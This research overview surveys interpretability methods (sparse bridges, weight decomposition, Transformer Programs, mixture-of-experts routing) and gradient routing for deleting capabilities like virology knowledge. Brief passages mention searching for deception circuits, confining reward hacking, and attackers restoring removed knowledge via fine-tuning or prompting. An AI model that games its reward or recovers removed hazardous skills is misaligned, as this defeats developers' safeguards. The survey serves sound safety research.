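Sparse networks take so much compute that, for large models, their main use may be to help explain what happens inside a dense network. Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between the two before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder that translates them back.

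Training rewards accurate translation between the two networks. It also runs computations that start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and rewards them for reproducing the dense network's original prediction. A network with many layers allows far too many combinations to try, so training uses only those that cross once.

The preliminary tests used four-layer networks. In the sparse network, the researchers found a channel that recorded the type of an opening quotation mark. They calculated how the channel would change if a double mark became a single one, translated this change through a bridge and added it to the dense network's activations. The dense network became much more likely to write a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that recorded whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense network's output again shifted in the expected direction,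 but less strongly.

These results show that the translated changes affect the dense network in a sensible way. They don't show that the dense network normally uses the same steps as the sparse one, since two networks can produce the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem, and ask whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a stand-in could conclude that the original is safe. The bridge tests can't support that conclusion, because they start from a feature found in the sparse network and so can't detect a mechanism that exists only in the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged networks on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute, but the same problem would remain.

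### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse network from scratch. They replace a weight matrix $W$ in an existing model with the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that contain many zeros. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector that enters the matrix, then

$$\mathbf{h}W \approx \mathbf{h}AB = \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{b}_i, \qquad z_i = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i,$$

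where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is a column of $A$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ a row of $B$. Each term acts as a new unit. It reads a few entries of the input, calculates one number $z_i$, and writes to a few entries of the output. Researchers can ablate it without changing the other terms in the sum.

When Yan and colleagues replaced a single MLP matrix, the method preserved the model's predictions as well as rival methods did, while using less than 1 per cent as much data. Its circuits also had fewer edges than theirs. Both results held for models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. Splitting the same GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors gave circuits with more edges, so the zeros in the sparse factors were responsible for at least part of the reduction in edges.

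They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Together, the small errors raised the loss to 3.90, but adjusting the remaining non-zero values brought it down to 3.44. A network they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, the two networks had circuits of similar quality. On the other two, ablating the circuits from the sparsely trained network hardly reduced performance.

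This comparison may be unfair to OpenAI's method, because about 68 per cent of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's sparsest networks, and the researchers had turned off the limit on activations. It still suggests that sparse circuits can take much less compute than OpenAI's figures imply.

A circuit with few edges can still contain units without clear meanings. Yan and colleagues examined six units that seemed important for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar and names. The researchers caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning. Fully replacing GPT-2's matrices and adjusting the values also produces a different model with a similar loss, so here too the stand-in may not be faithful to the original.

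### Networks that convert to Python

Transformer Programs, an earlier design, go further in making the whole network readable. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, give each variable in the residual stream its own slot, so that no two can overlap. An ordinary attention head uses a table of rules to choose one token, by default from anywhere in the input, and copies one of that token's variables into a new slot. A second type of head counts the tokens that match its rule, and each MLP is a look-up table.

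Training starts with blends of the possible rules and gradually narrows each blend to a single rule. A program then converts the trained network into Python code that, by construction, computes exactly the same function and leaves out no part of the network.

Small versions reached over 99 per cent accuracy on five of seven tasks, such as reversing or sorting a short list. At finding names in news articles, the best one scored 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. But accuracy fell quickly as lists grew longer or used more symbols, and in the hardest case it was over 50 percentage points below an ordinary transformer's. For many tasks, training failed to find a perfect program of this kind even though a person could write one.

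The code for sorting a list ran to about 300 lines and relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one head attended to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues ask whether such large programs are easier to understand. Readers can trace every variable, but for complex tasks they get a collection of small readable functions instead of one readable algorithm.

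### A readable program can still surprise its readers

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new programs and looked for mistakes. One program had to report how often each symbol appears in a list of up to seven symbols. It got every sampled test right, but when the list was seven copies of the number 4, it output six. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had seven as an answer.

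Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which all gave the right answer on every one of the 335,922 possible lists of one to seven symbols. An earlier network with the same design had failed on 42 of these lists, or about one in 8,000, which helps explain why ordinary testing had missed the problem. Here the researchers could explain the mistake from the code because it was short, and the task was simple enough to check the repair on every possible list.

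A second task was to list symbols from the most to the least common. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have answered 4, 3, 1 but answered 4, 4, 1. For the second place, one part of the program correctly counted four 4s. The final step then multiplied this count by a learned weight for each possible answer:

| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
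| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the right answer would have been slightly ahead, but the count reduced its score much more than 4's, so the program chose 4 again. Each line of code is easy to read, but whether a contribution is right depends on all the others. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned attention and MLP components, and the researchers did not recover its full ranking method. By Lipton's standards, a person could follow the steps for one short list, but many of the learned weights have no intuitive meaning.

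Reading the code of a finished network also reveals little about the blended version during training. On an addition task, a blended network got 90.5 per cent of answers right, but the Python code from the same point in training got only 14.2 per cent right.

### Whether a simplified account holds on new inputs

Most people need a summary to use even a complete program, and any summary, including a pruned circuit, leaves things out. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested such summaries on new inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. One method kept only the few directions that contributed most to the attention heads' keys and queries.

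The simplified models behaved much like the originals on inputs similar to the training data, but matched them less closely on unfamiliar inputs and often did worse. The same problem appeared when the researchers tested models of computer code on programming languages absent from their training data.

An account that understates a model's abilities can be as misleading for safety as one that overstates them. Suppose a circuit suggests that a model can write harmful code only in Python, but the full model can also write it in other languages. Someone who relied on the circuit would leave those languages without safeguards. Drori's pronoun circuits understated the full network's abilities in this way, since they failed on sentences that the network usually got right.

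The bracket circuit suggests a better way to test an account. Before running the full model, researchers can write down what the account predicts for inputs that differ from those they used to find it, including inputs where a simpler rule would give another answer. A correct prediction supports the account for that kind of input, but it doesn't rule out a second mechanism that becomes active on other kinds.

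## Measure what the experts in a mixture specialise in

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's MLP with several separate ones, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them to process each token. Skipping the other experts' weights saves computing time, whereas the scattered zeros in OpenAI's sparse networks save almost none. Developers adopted the design for large models because of this saving, and model families such as Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini now use it. Since each expert processes only some of the tokens, researchers have also hoped that each would specialise in a subject people could name.

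### What the router guarantees

For a token with vector $\mathbf{x}$, the router gives each of the $N$ experts a score, usually by multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by one learned vector per expert. It selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores and converts their scores into weights $g_i$. The layer's output is

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $E_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is zero for every expert that the router did not select. In each layer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts, and the research model OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. If the router compares only the two winners, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

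The equation guarantees that unselected experts do not affect this layer's output for this token. Replacing the third expert's weights with random ones would leave $\mathbf{y}$ unchanged. But the third expert may have processed an earlier token, and attention in a later layer can bring that result into this token's computation. The third expert's score can also affect $\mathbf{y}$, because some routers calculate the weights from all the scores before they select. With such a router, raising the third score from 0 to 0.9 would leave the selection unchanged but cut the first expert's weight from 0.64 to 0.57.

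The equation does not give an expert a single subject. That depends on training, where one of the pressures has nothing to do with meaning. Without intervention, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn very little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard version as

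$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e,$$

where $f_e$ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert $e$, $P_e$ is the average probability the router assigns to it, and $\alpha$ is a small constant such as 0.01. If four experts share the tokens equally, the loss is $\alpha$. If one expert gets everything, it is $4\alpha$.

A gentler version penalises only experts whose share of the routing falls outside a fixed range. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used 256 experts, so an equal share was 0.39 per cent, and allowed shares from 0.05 to 0.40 per cent. The proportion of unused experts fell from about 30 per cent in earlier versions to between 0 and 6 per cent. Both losses depend on each expert's share of the routing, regardless of what the tokens mean.

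### Less superposition in small mixtures

In theory, mixtures should be more readable because features sent to different experts don't share space and so cannot interfere with each other inside the experts. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. One network kept the 20 dimensions together, while the mixtures divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, and so had less superposition.

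The undivided network still reconstructed the features best at every level of sparsity, because superposition let it store more of them. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixtures therefore performed worse in this experiment, although Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixtures may offer readability without a loss of performance.

Most experts were also far from having a clean set of features. In a larger test with 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of superposition. Starting the router off with particular features assigned to each expert reduced that number to 335. In principle, a mixture could avoid superposition with one expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and five active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts.

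### Cleaner neurons inside an expert

These networks used synthetic data and had no attention. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models, some with experts and some without. They tested how well sparse probes could recognise a concept from 1 to 64 neurons. The number of neurons a probe needs shows how widely the network has spread the concept, and if one is enough, that neuron must follow the concept closely.

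The 58 concepts came from grammar, program code, the typesetting language LaTeX and ordinary text. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. In the mixtures, they trained separate probes for each expert on only the tokens routed to it. They reported the best expert for each concept in the mixtures and the best layer in ordinary models. Probes using a single neuron often did nearly as well as probes using 64 in the best experts, but much worse in ordinary MLPs. OLMoE beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Sparser routing was also associated with better results. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects about 6 per cent of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which selects 25 per cent.

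Two features of the comparison favour the mixtures. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its best result comes from 1,024 candidates, compared with one candidate per layer in an ordinary model. The router also does some of the sorting before the probe is applied, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive examples and wrongly labels few others as positive. If nine in ten of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95. The result points in the same direction as the toy networks, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

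Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added most to the residual stream, and a language model summarised these in one sentence. A second model used that sentence to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and one Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists, and that earlier researchers were wrong to look for specialisation in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular words.

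They support this by dividing the vocabulary into clusters and measuring how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some increase is expected whatever the experts do, because broad clusters average out differences that finer ones reveal. The small difference with 10 clusters is better evidence, because an expert in all of biology should have differed clearly from the average even with clusters that broad.

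A further test used sentences written to suit an expert's description. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should be active on the second "the" and promote "room". Herbst and colleagues tested 30 OLMoE experts this way, and in most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the word's logit or among the top eight. But the router selects only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the logit is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time, but because it selects only 8 of 64 experts, it leaves out an average expert 87.5 per cent of the time anyway. The useful result is that the router consistently selected the experts on the sentences written for them. The test calculated contributions without removing any experts, so it does not show what the model would do without them.

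### Unrelated reasons for selecting an expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) ask why the router selects a given expert. They contrast the hypothesis that each expert specialises in one coherent subject, such as medicine, with the hypothesis that it specialises in a collection of narrow topics with little in common. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so some topics must share an expert under either hypothesis. The hypotheses differ on whether the topics that share an expert are related.

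They started with the gap between an expert's score and the score it has to beat to be selected. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two experts are selected, the second expert's gap is 1 and the third's is −1. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the token's vector into features, and estimated how much removing each feature would reduce an expert's gap. For each expert, they kept the 20 features that most specifically supported its selection, and assigned no feature to more than one expert. A language model described the features, and a program grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

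If an expert had one subject, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random draw from 50 equal clusters, they would occupy on average

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

of them. The averages were 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each measured in one late layer. An expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to electronic components, to the endings of brand names, and to the punctuation of code and legal citations. Another responds to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

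Neither reference point is exact. An expert in medicine could reasonably have features in several of the 50 clusters, so a coherent subject need not give exactly 1. Clusters of unequal size would lower the chance figure below 16.6, so the experts might be closer to random than they look. Still, a single subject seems unlikely to cover 11 of 50 clusters. The autoencoders may also miss features, as they did in the synthetic tests of Korznikov and colleagues. They are better suited to this task than to most, though, because a router usually reads the token's vector with a single multiplication and so can respond only to directions.

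Lasy and colleagues also checked how often gpt-oss-20b sent text from 16 sources, such as GitHub and the research archive PubMed, to each expert. Most experts received text from each source roughly in proportion to that source's share of all the text. If the experts' subjects had matched the sources, a few experts would have received most of the text from each one.

They then wrote a description of each expert from its 45 most important features, and a language model used it to predict when the router would select the expert. The average F1 was 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of the words that most often went to the expert. In OLMoE, the figures were 0.60 and 0.34. Only 15 per cent of the test passages were positive, so always predicting selection would have scored 0.26. The descriptions did clearly better than both baselines, but in gpt-oss-20b more than half of the predicted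 selections did not happen.

### Why unrelated topics might share an expert

The first of two arguments in *RouterInterp* is that superposition does little harm when features are rarely active together. A passage about bruises seldom mentions diodes, so one expert can store features for both with little interference. Bruises and infections often occur together, so their features would interfere more if one expert stored both. The router can therefore reduce interference by sending related topics to different experts.

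The second argument is that load balancing discourages experts from specialising by subject. Suppose a batch contains one legal document and one medical document, and the layer has eight experts. The load-balancing loss is lowest when each expert gets an eighth of the tokens, so the router has to divide each document among several experts. If the next batch is about cookery and football, the same eight experts have to share those tokens. After many batches, every expert has processed parts of many subjects, and an expert that specialised in law would have raised the loss whenever a batch contained little law.

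This argument assumes that each batch covers few subjects. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which would normally include a wide range of text, yet its experts were about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b, whose batch size OpenAI has not published. The first argument doesn't have this problem, but neither has been tested directly. One test would be to train the same model with different batch sizes and count the clusters again.

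### How far both findings can hold

Herbst and colleagues probed neurons using tokens already routed to an expert, while Lasy and colleagues studied what causes the router to send tokens to an expert. Suppose the router selects an expert for 1,000 tokens, of which 300 are about injuries, 250 about electronic components, and the rest about a dozen other topics. Inside the expert, one neuron is active only for injuries and another only for components. A sparse probe would correctly identify neurons that each respond to one topic, and an analysis of the router would correctly show that it sends the expert tokens about unrelated topics.

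The one-sentence descriptions fit the second finding less well. If this expert makes its largest additions on words for injuries, the 20 strongest passages could all be about injuries. The description "responds to injuries" would then score well on other strong passages but miss 70 per cent of what the expert does. The test of softmax linear units had the same weakness.

Lasy and colleagues evaluated this method of description with their own test. It scored 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE, where it did worse than the simple word lists. For 19 per cent of the OLMoE experts, the description was so narrow that it scored zero. These figures are not comparable with the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because half of the passages in the Herbst test were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67, and its scoring model accepted looser matches. The new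 test also favours descriptions of the router, since it is based on when the router selects an expert and not on what the expert then adds.

The claim that neurons in experts tend to be less polysemantic still holds after the second study. Herbst and colleagues' broader conclusion, that mixtures are inherently interpretable at the level of experts, is less well supported. Their descriptions may cover what an expert does most strongly, but not everything the router uses it for. They advise readers to treat the descriptions as tentative and not to rely on interpretability alone as a safety guarantee.

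Two percentages would make such descriptions easier to judge. In the example, injuries account for 300 of the expert's 1,000 tokens, so its specialisation is 30 per cent exclusive. If the text contains 500 tokens about injuries, the expert handles 60 per cent of them, so its specialisation is 60 per cent complete. Other researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, or switched refusals on and off through a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues point out that these results show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else.

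### Designs with more or narrower experts

If topics share experts because there are too few experts, one solution is to add many more. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports that Monet, a 2025 design by Park and colleagues, has about 262,000 experts. Monet saves a great deal of storage by building each expert from two shared halves, since 512 first halves and 512 second halves make 262,144 pairs. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts, but they warn that very large numbers can exceed what makes the best use of computing power. Adding experts can also make each one's specialisation more exclusive but less complete, since several experts may share a topic.

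*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes MoE-X, whose experts use ReLU, which leaves many neurons at exactly zero. Its router favours experts in which few neurons would be active for the token. Running every expert to count its active neurons would lose the computation that a mixture saves, so the router estimates the number from simple statistics of each expert's weights. Fewer active neurons should mean less superposition within an expert, but the router can still send tokens about unrelated subjects, such as bruises and diodes, to the same expert.

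A third design, *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), lets each expert add only to its own entries of the residual stream. By construction, the position of a number shows which expert wrote it, but it doesn't show what the number means. In a test with 128 synthetic features, a version with eight experts produced exact reconstructions of the input more often than an ordinary mixture did in four of five settings, with a third fewer parameters.

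### Experts with one direction in and one out

The experts in geometric routing are as small as possible. Each multiplies the token's vector by one set of weights to get a single number, applies a fixed function to it, and adds one fixed direction, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Each expert is in effect a single neuron with its own place in the router. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained language models with 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers.

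The router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose positions, called centroids, are closest in angle to the token's. Ternovtsii and Bilak say this makes an expert's role readable from its centroid, though a centroid is a list of numbers and people still have to find out what lies near it. An ordinary router also compares the token with one vector per expert, but the vectors' lengths affect its scores too. In their study of 256-expert models, they trained both types of router with the same procedure. The ordinary one predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.45 against 12.57, and the experts were about equally specialised. They concluded that the training procedure matters more for specialisation than the type of router.

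Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the ten words that each tiny expert's output direction promotes most. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. They judged about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts to be clear specialists. Another 8 per cent respond to one kind of token and promote another, such as responding to verb stems and promoting endings. About 12 per cent mostly handle very common tokens and stray symbols, and the remaining 65 per cent are moderately polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts monosemantic by construction, but the construction guarantees one output direction per expert, and by their own count one direction often has several meanings.

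They also tested whether the clear specialists affect the output. They steered the model by moving a token's position towards the centroid of an expert in words about time. On 44 varied prompts, the total probability of such words rose by a median of 321 per cent, and it rose on all but one. Large percentages are easier to reach when the starting probability is low, but on prompts chosen to suit the expert it still rose from 0.17 to 0.49. For geography the median increase was 56 per cent, and for words about family and other social groups the increase was only 3 per cent. Moving the position also changes the token's distance from every other expert in the layer, so not all of the effect may come from the target expert. When they steered towards two experts in the same layer at once, the effect on words about time fell from 567 to 41 per cent. With the second expert in a different layer, it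 stayed at 513 per cent.

Blocking a single expert gives clearer evidence. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34 per cent, and blocking the geography expert lowered the probability of place names and similar words by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak comparison. The router uses at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts for a token, and blocking an expert it wouldn't have used cannot change the layer's output. A better control would block another expert that the router had selected.

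In a further test, replacing the geography expert's output direction reduced the probability of geographical words by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and did not change it on unrelated ones.

These results show that some experts contribute substantially to what their labels describe, but that the specialisation is incomplete. About two-thirds of the probability of words about time remained after the researchers blocked the expert. Blocking 99 of its neighbours as well made no further difference, so the remaining probability must come from other parts of the network. The models had only 76 to 84 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia articles, and larger experts may behave differently. Steering raised the probability of military and legal words by only about 20 per cent, and Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that content relevant to safety may be spread over more experts. Developers who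 want to remove a skill by deleting an expert would have to train the model to confine the skill to that expert.

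## Train a capability into parameters that can be deleted

Gradient routing is one way to confine a skill to chosen parameters. Developers decide in advance which weights will learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Gradient Routing* as an alternative to understanding a whole network. They argue that safety may require controlling only a few critical things, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity to deceive.

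### How gradient routing works

Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient, which measures how fast the error on an example would rise if that weight increased. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask before that step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m\, g,$$

where $w$ is the weight, $g$ its gradient, $\eta$ the step size and $m$ the mask. The mask depends on the example. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 leaves the weight where it was.

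Suppose a network has one weight to keep and one to delete, and a passage about viruses gives them gradients of 0.4 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would lower them by 0.04 and 0.03. Multiplying the gradients by masks of 0 and 1 leaves the first weight unchanged and lowers the second by 0.03. Both weights are still used to predict the passage, because the mask affects only the update.

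To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some layers before training starts.
2. Route: train on all the data, but label some of it as hazardous and mask its gradients so that, in those layers, it mainly updates the new neurons.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on harmless data to repair the damage.

They first checked that information goes where the masks direct it. They trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half, with a penalty on large values. A new decoder trained on the second half alone could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary network trained on only five of the digits could rebuild the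 other five quite well, so withholding data doesn't always prevent a network from learning the matching ability.

### The virology test

In the largest test, Cloud and colleagues used a language model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neuron positions in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they trained the model on general text for 32 steps. To imitate an attacker, they then trained it for 20 steps on two passages of hazardous biology and recorded the step at which it predicted such text best.

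| Loss | Hazardous biology | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 2.596 | 2.925 |
| Straight after deletion | 4.283 | 4.864 |
| After repair and retraining | 2.778 | 2.957 |
| Lasting increase | 0.182 | 0.032 |

Deletion alone damaged the model's predictions of general text slightly more than those of hazardous text, so the neurons were far from exclusive to hazardous text. The repair removed nearly all the general damage. Afterwards, perplexity remained about 20 per cent higher for hazardous biology and 3 per cent higher for general text. The effect was selective but modest, and the model still predicted hazardous biology better than general text.

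When Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, the loss on hazardous text was still 0.171 higher, so the model had also become worse at predicting the surrounding text, even though they hadn't routed it.

### Absorption

Developers can leave hazardous data out of training if they can label it, but labels are never complete, and a network can learn a subject from the passages that a filter misses. Gradient routing may cope better with missing labels because of absorption, the tendency of related unlabelled data to use the same removable parameters. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, labelled data build useful features in the removable neurons, which then help to predict unlabelled passages on the same subject. The errors on those passages shrink, so the other weights have less to learn from them.

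Suppose a prediction is the sum of a weight to keep and a weight to delete, and the right answer is 1. If both weights start at 0, an unlabelled example produces an error of 1. Training that splits the correction equally raises each weight to 0.5, so deletion removes only half of what the network learned. But if labelled examples have already raised the removable weight to 0.9, the error is only 0.1. The same training then raises the weight to keep to just 0.05, so deletion removes 95% of what the network learned.

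Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. They also tested DEMix, which has one expert for labelled stories and another for everything else, and it failed unless every forest story was labelled. This fits the explanation, because DEMix uses only one expert at a time, so the forest expert took no part in processing unlabelled stories and could not reduce the errors on them.

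### Selective gradient masking

The original masks left some routes open. To see why, consider an MLP without its minor details:

$$\mathbf{h} = f(W_1\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{y} = W_2\mathbf{h}.$$

Training computes gradients backwards, from the output $\mathbf{y}$ to the input $\mathbf{x}$. The original method masks the gradient at the neurons $\mathbf{h}$, which stops the corresponding weights in $W_1$ from being updated. But the gradient for $W_2$ depends only on $\mathbf{h}$ and the gradient at $\mathbf{y}$, so hazardous data can still update $W_2$. The method also masks only some layers, and its masks distort the gradients of earlier layers because they interrupt the backward calculation.

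Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced selective gradient masking to close these gaps. Their program calculates every gradient normally and only then sets the gradients of the retained weights to zero, in all layers. It also switches the removable weights off for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. If biology is the subject to remove, the rules are:

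| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Removable only |
| Labelled as harmless | Retained only | Retained only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

These rules guarantee that text labelled as biology never directly updates a retained weight, but any biology in the unlabelled text still can. Labelled text can also influence the retained weights indirectly. It changes the removable weights, which affect how the network processes unlabelled text and therefore the gradients that update the retained weights. Researchers therefore have to measure whether deleting the removable weights removes the knowledge.

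### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The articles that an automatic classifier labelled as biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, the researchers made 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads removable. They compared the result with two filters on the training data. The weak filter left out the biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

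To make the losses easier to compare, they calculated how much computing power ordinary training would have needed to reach the same performance. In the table, 100 per cent means performance equal to the unfiltered model's.

| Equivalent training compute | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
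| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved far more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. It lost the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the compute spent on general knowledge (the paper also gives 6 per cent). The filtered models exceeded 100 per cent because they trained on additional general articles in the time saved on biology.

The classifier's mistakes in this experiment are unknown, so the researchers also ran a test with controlled errors. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish stories hidden among the unlabelled data, and tried to remove its Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. Masking lost effectiveness more slowly and removed more Spanish at every error rate above zero. With 1 per cent of the Spanish hidden, masking removed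 almost as much as a perfect filter would have, although the resulting model's English was only as good as that of a filtered model 80 per cent of the way through training.

Shilov and colleagues then calculated how much of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the retained weights. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. With filtering, the leakage would be 100 per cent by definition. Leakage after deletion fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. These figures may be too low, because deletion can make the loss look superficially high and the researchers did not correct for this here, as they did elsewhere.

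The reason for the low leakage is less certain. Relative to their size, the removable weights received much larger updates from unlabelled Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts. But the retained weights received updates of similar size from both languages. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient routing on pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters, aiming to confine reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They distinguish two effects that the original account of absorption combines. Features in the removable weights may shrink the error, so that every weight changes less, as in the example with 0.9. The removable weights may also take a larger share of the remaining change. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for this second effect, and they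 call their evidence for it weak.

### How hard the knowledge is to relearn

A model can perform badly on a subject and still retain most of its knowledge of it. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a standard way to remove knowledge after training, scrambles a model's internal representations of hazardous text, but fine-tuning can quickly undo this. Shilov and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

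The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology to recover fully. The model with the weak filter needed 85 million, and the models with the strict filter and selective gradient masking each needed 92 million. Those 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of the biology the classifier found in the training data, so an attacker would have to teach the subject almost from scratch. Part of the masked model's resistance comes from its slightly lower general ability. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its later progress matched the weakly filtered model's. An attacker might also settle for partial recovery.

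A user could also restore a deleted capability without retraining the model, by pasting a virology manual into the prompt. The training rules control what the weights learn from biology articles, but they don't stop the model from applying instructions in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on filtered data have this weakness and expect theirs to share it, but they did not test this. Their models were also too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills, so all these results concern how well the models predict text.

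A developer might want to keep the full model, with nothing deleted, for trusted users such as vaccine researchers. With strict masking, that model was no better at biology than one trained normally with 15 per cent of the compute, because biology data could update so few weights. Letting biology data also update some of the retained weights made the full model much better at biology, and deletion still removed most of that ability. But this gives up part of the guarantee about which data can update which weights.

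### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, deliberately make that exchange. Their design, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP. With $h$ as the input, the layer computes

$$E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the main MLP, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and the developer sets each switch $m_i$ to 1 or 0. Unlike an ordinary mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router. Four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, give 16 possible combinations after one training run. With filtering, each combination would need a run of its own.

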